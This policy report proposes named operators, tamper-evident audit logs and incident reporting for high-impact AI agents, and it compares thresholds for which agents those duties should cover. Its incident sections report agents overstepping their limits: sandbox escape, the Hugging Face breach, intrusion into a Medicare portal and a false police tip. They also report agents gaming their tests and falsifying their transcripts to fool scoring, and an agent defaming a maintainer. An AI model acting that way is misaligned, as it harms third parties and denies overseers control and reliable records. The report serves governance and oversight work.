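# Named operators, auditable actions and incident reporting for high-impact AI agents

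## What the proposal asks for and who stands behind an agent

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by acting through software tools with limited human direction. Agents send messages, change files, write code, place orders and pay for them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. One proposal for governing high-impact agents, those whose possible actions are serious enough to warrant special rules, is based on three duties. A named party must answer for the agent, the agent's actions must leave a record that an outsider can check, and someone must report what happened when the agent goes wrong.

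A dispute in February 2026 shows what can happen without these measures. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a minor performance improvement. Shambaugh rejected the code, which was clearly AI-generated (Willison, 2026). The agent behind the account, called MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

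Shambaugh had no idea whose agent it was. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he worked from the public activity data of GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and found that the agent had run day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. He called it untraceable. He asked for rules on identifying agents, on tracing who owns them and on the liability of their operators. (An operator is the party that runs an agent, sets its task and limits, and can stop it.)

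Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and described the episode as a social experiment (The Decoder, *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). The fullest account is Shambaugh's follow-up, which AI Incident Database reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and that they supervised it only with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

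Shambaugh could check very little of this. He had only GitHub's log, so he estimated the probabilities: 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human had been posing as an AI all along. He guessed carefully and listed his evidence for each possibility, but a reliable record of what the operator typed during those 59 hours would have made guessing unnecessary.

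### How the three duties depend on each other

"Operator of record" here means the party in the first duty, the one party formally named as answerable for an agent before it acts. The phrase has no fixed legal meaning. If the agent MJ Rathbun had had an operator of record, Shambaugh could have asked that operator to shut it down on the first day. Instead, the agent kept running for most of a week. But a name alone would not have told him whether the operator had ordered the attack.

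That requires an audit log, a time-ordered record of the agent's tool actions and the permissions under which it took them. A tool action is one thing an agent does outside its own text, such as making a payment, sending a message or changing a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that such a log must let authorised parties reconstruct and verify what the agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. Verification matters because the log could often embarrass whoever keeps it. Rathbun's operator published the agent's "soul" document, a plain-English file describing the personality it should adopt, but Shambaugh had to allow that the file might be an invention. This is the reason for the further demand that logs be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can detect any later change.

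A log without a name is not enough either. Shambaugh used GitHub's data to chart the agent's activity hour by hour, but the data did not show who was behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how victims generally see the harm but not the account behind it. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to accounts, but no efficient way to find the right session. The same gap between victim and host appeared when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, finds a related gap in the European Union, where the law increasingly settles which organisation must explain an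 automated decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so.

Incident reporting depends on the other two duties, naming an operator and keeping actions auditable. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it. Someone has to be responsible for reporting such an event, and that person needs evidence to put in the report. Audits also depend on reporting, because outsiders seldom know which log to ask for until they learn from a report that something happened. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in November in *AI Goes Off Script*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that existing reporting rules do not reliably bring incidents to light or lead to independent investigations.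 The public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

None of this would stop an operator determined to hide. Shambaugh himself pointed out that people already run open-source models on their own computers, beyond the reach of the big laboratories' safeguards. The duties would mainly affect other operators. A careless operator would know that harm can be traced to them by name, and a bank or website could turn away an agent without a named operator. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed a similar compromise, in which agents could stay anonymous in many circumstances but a counterparty could demand identification before a transaction involving money or private data.

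### What an agent consists of

Different parties supply different components of an agent, so deciding whom to name requires some idea of how an agent works. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the main components. The central one is a model, usually a large language model, which reads and produces text but cannot by itself take an action such as paying an invoice. The controlling software around it, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls scaffolding, gives the model its instructions and whatever the agent has stored in memory. The model proposes a step, the scaffolding passes that step to a tool (such as a browser, database or payment service), and the result goes back to the model, which proposes another step. This loop continues until the task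 is done or something stops it.

Permissions determine how much this loop can affect. An agent that can place orders with a supplier, rather than only read its catalogue, can waste money as well as time. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, its freedom to choose its own steps. The two vary independently, so an agent with wide permissions may need a human's approval for every action, and one with narrow permissions may run unattended for weeks. The May 2026 version of IMDA's framework added controls and logging to its list of an agent's core components.

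Agents can also start other agents. In what IMDA calls the "supervisor" arrangement, one agent hands parts of a task to specialised agents, using them much like any other tool. Chan and colleagues warned in the 2024 paper that each sub-agent can separately malfunction or be compromised by an attacker, and that stopping the main agent may leave its sub-agents running. They added that no method existed for detecting when an agent had created a sub-agent.

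An investigator therefore learns rather little from knowing which model an agent uses. The same model can power an agent that drafts replies for a human to send and an agent that empties a bank account, and the difference lies in parts chosen by people other than the model's developer.

### Who stands behind it

In an invented example, a hotel chain licenses a purchasing agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on a model that another firm trained. An employee in the chain's purchasing office tells the agent to buy 4,800 towels for the hotels at the lowest price. The agent starts one sub-agent to collect quotes and another to check delivery dates. It chooses a small linen mill, places the order and pays through an online payment service.

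The mill quotes its prices per towel but takes orders by the dozen, and the sub-agent that collects quotes leaves this out of its summary. The agent orders 4,800 dozen, or 57,600 towels. The chain never set a limit on single payments, so the payment goes through. The mill turns away other customers to make room for the order, and two weeks later the chain cancels it.

| Party | In the example | What it controls | What it sees of the mistake |
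|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The firm that trained the model | The model's general behaviour | Text entering and leaving the model |
| Agent vendor | The software company | Scaffolding, built-in tools, default limits | Whatever steps its software records |
| Deploying company | The hotel chain | The agent's permissions and budget | The order and the payment |
| Instructing user | The employee | The task | The agent's summary of its work |
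| Tool provider | The payment service | Whether a payment goes through | Payer, payee and amount |
| Affected third party | The linen mill | Nothing inside the agent | An order, then a cancellation |

Almost every party in the table could have prevented the loss. A better model might have detected that the total was absurd. The vendor could have made the agent ask for approval above a certain sum, the chain could have set a ceiling, the employee could have checked the order, and the payment service could have queried an unusually large payment. Shavit and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical assistant that is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. Since several parties could have stepped in, each can blame another, and the blame may fall on one that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. Shavit and colleagues therefore propose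 a minimum rule that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

The rule leaves open which entity that should be, and when to decide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favours deciding beforehand by attaching accountability to roles such as system owner or approver, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor after harm occurs. In the hotel case, finding that actor could take months, and it might well be a sub-agent, which nobody can sue.

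These roles have no settled names, and "operator" is the term most likely to mislead. Chocron and colleagues use it for whoever builds and deploys the agent and holds the account with the company that hosts the model. In the hotel example, that could be the vendor. If the operator is instead the party that runs the agent, sets its task and limits, and can stop it, the hotel chain fits better, although the vendor may also be able to switch the agent off. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, the system deployer and the user, and note that two firms can share a role or one firm can hold several. MJ Rathbun's operator was both deployer and user, which makes that case simpler than most commercial ones.

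### Where the idea came from

The 2023 white paper already contained most of what the proposal asks for. It suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the party accountable for the agent. It also suggested a ledger where users could see what their agents had done.

In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues developed such suggestions into a systematic set of options. They examined three ways to get "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents and where, why and how they use them.

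Agent identifiers are labels on an agent's actions. Their designers have to choose which actions carry the label, who can read it, and whether it identifies a specific agent or only shows that some agent was involved. An identifier can also link to an "agent card" that lists the parties behind the agent. In the paper's example, a regulator hears from third parties that an agent is running financial scams, matches the identifier on the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

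Real-time monitoring means checking actions as they happen and blocking or pausing suspicious ones. It can be done without keeping records, which makes it easier for businesses worried about confidentiality to accept. But it catches only problems that someone can recognise immediately.

Activity logs fill that gap by letting investigators trace harm back to its cause. Both the deployer and the tool provider can keep logs, which record different things. In the hotel example, investigators might find in the vendor's log that the detail about dozens was lost, but they would see only a large payment in the payment service's log.

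Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if agents come to act for people in most of their affairs, a record of what agents do will be nearly a record of what people do, and a government or company could abuse it. They therefore tie the amount of data collected to the risk of the activity, and do not call for immediate adoption. They also concede that the measures work best when a company runs the agent as a service, and that a user who runs a downloaded model can bypass that company.

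Hadfield (2024), a professor of law and economics, was less tentative in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, published in *Fortune* that October. She observed that a new business must register a name, an address and a person whom others can sue, while an AI agent could start doing business without any of these. "Who are you going to sue?" she asked of an agent that made off with a customer's deposit. She called for registration of agents that take part in online transactions, and for every transaction to disclose an identified person or business that is legally responsible for the agent. She doubted that this would be enough, because courts seldom hold people responsible for what they could not foresee, and she raised the possibility of making agents themselves legally responsible, as corporations are.

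*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which has Hadfield among its senior authors, combines named parties and incident reporting in one design. It proposes "identity binding", which means verifying who a person or company is, then tying that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate and a registry tie a car to its driver. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when someone has grounds to ask. In the paper's sketch of a company staffed by agents, at least one human is able to answer for each agent's actions. The paper also proposes channels through which people and other agents could report incidents. It notes that someone who has dealt with an anonymous agent may have nothing to report that an investigator could follow up, a problem Shambaugh ran into a year later.

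## Incidents of 2026 in which agents acted beyond their instructions

Shambaugh could not find the agent's operator. Several other agent incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which are easy to find, but those affected still had trouble learning what had happened. Hugging Face had to detect an intrusion by OpenAI's agents on its own, and the Australian agency in charge of Medicare heard nothing from OpenAI for 83 days. The companies were training or testing these agents, so no customer had given the agents instructions.

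### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its newest models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of arbitrary data that proves the break-in worked. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that gave them no intended way to reach the internet or one another. OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, so that it could see the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release took most of the actions that followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, took some of them.

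Some of the tasks were impossible because they specified a weakness that nobody could have exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of the company's models had solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software, and the notes grew into a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198. They also found a way onto the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July they collected login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, entered Hugging Face's production systems (those that serve real users), ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

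The best figures for the scale of the attack come from outside investigators whom OpenAI allowed to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Together the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

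Wijk and colleagues also conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack. Many had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

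The agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts, so they researched ways to edit, fake or delete them. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had in places made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the faking the investigators saw was on a small scale, but it matters for auditing because an agent's own transcript is the most obvious source for an audit log.

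OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff let the run continue. On 5 July, after the shared software service had crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents had a new board running the next day. By OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the response did not know about the earlier board or did not grasp what it meant.

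Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly described the attacker as a system of autonomous agents. The company had reconstructed the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but it could not tell which model was behind the agents or whose they were. It reported the matter to law enforcement.

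The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, was about unusual activity inside its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its breach. The two companies compared other traces and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because the company did not learn of the breach until a week afterwards.

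Much of this account has support from two sides, because the victim kept its own log. The outside investigation adds a good deal about what the agents did and why, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had some 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

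Their remit did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June, the part most embarrassing to OpenAI, comes from OpenAI.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Three weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent carried out another intrusion without the company's knowledge. During training, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public files. The website is run by Services Australia, the government agency that administers the country's universal healthcare system.

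The harm seems to have been slight. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics such as spending data, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, and OpenAI's review found no sign that it had opened patient records.

The delays are unusually well documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June. (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which was still the date in the United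 States.) OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security problems. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had been able to read and do on the server, and offered a briefing. Staff first saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, during their daily check of the inbox.

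The government caused some of the remaining delay. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese made the incident public on 23 September at the United Nations General Assembly.

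OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, apologised for the access and for the company's response. It refers to "Australian government websites", plural. Fischer and Presta note its admission that OpenAI should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Such delays are common and understandable, since early findings are often wrong, but with earlier notice Services Australia could have been repairing a weakness on a public website in August.

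### Gemini and the three companies

In May, an outside security firm, Irregular, tested the hacking ability of Google's Gemini models with a "capture the flag" exercise. Gemini had to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company, which had the same name as a real one, inside a test environment. The model had internet access, which Irregular had not intended, and it broke into the systems of three real companies using hacking techniques that Sabin (2026) calls basic in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

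Whether Gemini went beyond its instructions is debatable. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, who said that the model thought the sites were within the scope of its test and stopped in all three cases when it realised the companies were real. If so, Gemini was mistaken about its scope, whereas many of the agents at Hugging Face noted that they were out of bounds and carried on. Either way, all three companies suffered an intrusion. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the episode to human error and reports that Gemini apparently took no information.

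Google trained the model, but Irregular, a contractor, ran the test. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular, bringing the number of developers affected to four.

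Irregular says that it notified all the relevant companies in late July. Adkins said in a statement that Google had made sure the three affected companies knew, but she gave no date. The public found out on 18 September from *The Wall Street Journal*. Fischer and Presta say that Google had known for nearly two months by then and spoke up only when the newspaper asked for comment.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

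Besides its incidents linked to Irregular, Anthropic disclosed two that involved no break-in. In one test, a model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

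The gap between May and August is troubling because either nobody at Anthropic had noticed the first applications by August, or someone had and the fix had not worked.

The second case came to light at about the same time. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained that Anthropic had taken roughly two months to detect and report the tip.

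Neither action required hacking skill. Anyone can submit a visa form or contact the police, and an intrusion detection tool would probably not have flagged either action. A false tip could still do more damage than some of the break-ins if officers acted on it before anyone discovered where it came from.

### The matplotlib attack

Unlike all of these, MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, was being run by a private individual in ordinary use. The operator had set it to fix bugs in scientific software. They came forward after six days, but this did not identify them.

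According to Shambaugh, the operator remains anonymous, so he cannot verify the operator's explanation. Its most important claim is that the operator neither ordered nor read the post, which is also the claim the operator had the most reason to make.

### How long each notice took

The table gives the date of each event, with the number of days since then in brackets. Where sources give only a month or part of one, a range covers the earliest to the latest possible date, with "early" meaning the first ten days of a month and "late" meaning the 21st onwards.

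| Incident | Event | Company or operator aware | Affected party told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | February | Not known | By an unnamed operator (6) | February, by Shambaugh |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 at most) | 10 September (83) | 23 September, by the prime minister (96) |
| Hugging Face | 11 July, entry to production systems | 19 July, first alert (8) | 20 July (9) | 16 July, by Hugging Face (5); 21 July, by OpenAI (10) |
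| Gemini | May | Late July, from Irregular (51–91) | Google gave no date | 18 September, by *The Wall Street Journal* (110–140) |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | By October | October, by Anthropic (at least 123 after the first) |
| Police tip | July | Late September (52–91) | Early October (62–101) | October, by Anthropic |

The Hugging Face figures make OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because they count from when the agents entered production systems. Staff dismissed the alert on 27 June, 23 days before OpenAI notified Hugging Face.

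Each delay has two parts, the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell those affected. In the Hugging Face case, the second part was one day. In the police case, Anthropic took at least 52 days to notice the tip, then at most 19 days to tell those affected. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have made little difference in either case. The Medicare case is the exception, because OpenAI knew of the intrusion for at least 29 days before it sent the email. Faster notice in the other cases would have required better monitoring or routine searches of old records. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion through a retrospective search, though nearly two months late.

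Reporting by Reuters forced another disclosure from OpenAI in September. The news agency reported that a swarm of the company's agents had hijacked a communally edited German site earlier in the year. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, and said that such incidents needed more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

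Outsiders can check some of these accounts much better than others. Hugging Face had its own log to compare with OpenAI's, and Australia's parliament has the emails. For Gemini, the public has *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting and statements from Google and Irregular, both of which had reason to play the matter down. The State Department and the Philadelphia police could confirm what they received, but only Anthropic has records of what the models were doing when they sent it and when its staff first noticed. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the police probably would not have learned that an AI model had written the tip.

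## Which agents count as high-impact

The duties need a threshold, because a rule covering every agent that can send the police a false tip would cover most agents in use. Lawmakers and researchers have based thresholds on the size of the model or its developer, the field in which people use the system, how independently it works, and what it can do. Depending on the threshold, the hotel chain and MJ Rathbun's operator could have all three duties or none.

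### Model size and company revenue

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates the companies that train the largest models. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures (New York State Senate). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version of the Act leaves out "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to mimic a larger one.

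A company planning such a large training run usually knows in advance that the law will apply to it. The threshold also suits the danger both legislatures had in mind, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A model can contribute to such an incident by giving expert help with a biological or chemical weapon, which it can do in text without any tools.

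The duties apply only to developers, which is a problem for agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on other companies' models. OpenAI would have duties under these laws, but the hotel chain, its software vendor and MJ Rathbun's operator would not. New York requires large developers to file the names of a contact and two substitutes, but those people answer official inquiries about the company and its compliance, not about a particular agent's actions.

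### Field of use

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by what they are for. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, credit assessment, migration, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into medical devices, machinery and other products that have their own safety laws can also be high-risk.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, so they do not yet apply to any agent. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as National Law Review reports, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

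The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) classify systems by their intended purpose. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a provider must assess that purpose before putting a system on the market, and a system intended for none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk under Annex III. This works well for software that ranks job applicants, but less well for a general assistant with a web browser, which might both book flights and screen job applicants. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, makes the same criticism of use-based rules.

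### Autonomy

Interface instead proposes five levels of autonomy, modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles. That law shifts liability from the person in the driving seat to the manufacturer or software developer while the vehicle drives itself. An agent at Level 1 or 2 does narrow tasks under close supervision, while one at Level 5 chooses and carries out its own actions with minimal human involvement. The level depends on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use external tools and websites. Interface designed the levels mainly to help courts divide liability, but suggests regulators could also use them to decide which systems a law covers.

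The idea is appealing because nobody is there to catch an unattended agent's mistake. It could also influence design. Interface expects that if the law demanded more care at Level 5, developers might favour Level 3 or 4 agents that stop for approval before a payment.

Autonomy is hard to measure, as Interface concedes, because it depends on the agent's tools, the limits on its deployment and how people work with it. An employee who approves every order without reading it gives an agent more freedom than its settings suggest. A highly autonomous agent can also be harmless, and one that renames someone's holiday photos overnight does not need an operator of record.

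### What the agent can do

Singapore's IMDA framework has organisations assess the severity of a possible mistake separately from its likelihood. The severity factors include access to sensitive data, access to outside systems, the power to change data rather than only read it, and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. The framework treats autonomy as a factor in likelihood rather than severity, along with task complexity, exposure to untrusted websites and the number of interacting agents.

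Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends partly on other people. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it cannot recall an email from an outsider's inbox, and a contract creates obligations for both sides. In the towel example, the hotel chain could cancel its order, but the mill had already turned other customers away.

IMDA sets no cut-off, but it describes a company that set its own. Dayos, a Singapore automation firm, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as correcting the links between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must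 approve it. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos therefore rates types of action rather than whole agents.

### Four hard examples

Each of these invented cases would count as high-impact under some thresholds but not others. A plumbing firm uses an agent built on a small model to pay its suppliers' invoices. A publisher uses the most powerful model on sale to draft letters, which its staff edit and send. A hobbyist runs a downloaded model on a home computer and lets it post online. A ticket reseller runs 500 agents, each with permission to buy two concert tickets.

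| Example | Model size and revenue | EU field of use | Autonomy | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model paying invoices | No | No | Depends on who approves payments | Yes |
| Powerful model drafting letters | Its developer only | Only for a listed purpose | No | No |
| Hobbyist's local model | Not the hobbyist | Unlikely | Yes, if unattended | Probably |
| 500 ticket-buying agents | The developer at most | No | Probably not, as each task is narrow | Only if counted together |

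The plumbing firm's agent is the best argument against a threshold based on model size. It could empty the company's account, and the loss would be the same whatever the model's size. The EU list would not cover this agent either, because it includes assessing a person's credit but not paying a bill.

Leaving out the publisher's agent seems right, since a person reads every letter before it goes out. The same model could still give someone dangerous advice. That risk is a reason to keep laws like SB 53 for developers alongside any rule for agents, but it doesn't justify making the publisher keep an audit log.

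The hobbyist resembles MJ Rathbun's operator, although that operator used models from several companies. Models on home computers are a serious matter. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available local models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. A threshold based on actions would at least apply to the hobbyist, even if one who hides is hard to find. It is less clear that every agent able to post in public should count as high-impact. A post accusing a named person is hard to take back, but most posts do no harm, and an agent needs the same permissions for both.

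The EU draft treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision among six agents. An action-based threshold could do the same for the ticket agents by adding up the permissions of all the agents that one operator runs, which comes to 1,000 tickets in the reseller's case. That would not help with agents belonging to different operators. In IMDA's example, rival firms' pricing agents watch one another and settle on higher prices without any instruction to collude, and no single operator's total would look high.

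### How many agents each threshold would catch

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Nobody has a census of the agents themselves. The tools came from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server here is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein found 73,338 possible servers, mostly on GitHub, and used a language model to discard those that were not genuine or listed no clear tools, which left 19,388.

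The language model then sorted the tools into three categories: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Human validators agreed with its classifications 81% of the time. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in a US government database, in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer.

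Of the published tools, 51% were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as computer administration, and software and IT accounted for 67% of all tools. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicted. The number of servers offering payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

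These figures allow rough estimates of what each threshold would cover. A threshold that included every agent able to change anything would cover about 64,000 of the published tools and nearly two-thirds of recent downloads, including tools that only edit a file. A threshold limited to payments would cover about 8% of the servers. The EU list would probably cover few agents. Tools for education and human resources were 1% of the total, and a mixed group that included healthcare, public safety and logistics was another 5%. Some of the 18% for business and finance might assess credit, but many tools in all these groups would serve no purpose on the EU list.

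Stein's data can't be used to count how many agents run on frontier models. That matters little for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which would reach a small number of developers and no operators. The data also don't measure autonomy, because it depends on how someone configures the agent. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents, in which 68% restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in. An autonomy threshold of ten steps would cover about a third of deployments.

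A rule based on a list of dangerous tools would also miss agents that act through general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer. An agent with a browser can pay a bill or submit a visa application without a dedicated tool for either. In the same count, general-purpose tools were only 14% of published tools but had reached half of downloads by the end of the period, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved the power to act. Treating every agent that can act through these tools as high-impact would bring in nearly half of all downloads.

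These shares all describe tools rather than agents, and one agent may have dozens. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures, which count installations rather than use. The collection also leaves out companies' private tools, which may have some of the riskiest permissions.

### The case for a threshold based on actions

An agent that can only read and reason may deceive its user, as Stein notes, but it needs a tool to send money or delete a database. The publisher's letters are a partial exception, since text can do harm through the person who reads it. But in that case a human takes the final step, and courts have long experience of judging human actions under existing law.

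The worst an agent can do usually depends more on its permissions than on its model or its industry. Of the plumbing firm's agent and the publisher's, the one with the weaker model can do more damage. The model still matters, since a more capable one can do more with the same browser.

Someone must also be able to know, before the agent starts, that it is above the threshold. Permissions suit this fairly well, because a person usually grants them and can list them. Under SB 53, California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and favour ones that are simple, that companies can apply in advance and that outsiders can verify. It is easier for a bank to confirm that an agent has authority to pay up to $10,000 than for an outsider to confirm how much computing went into a model.

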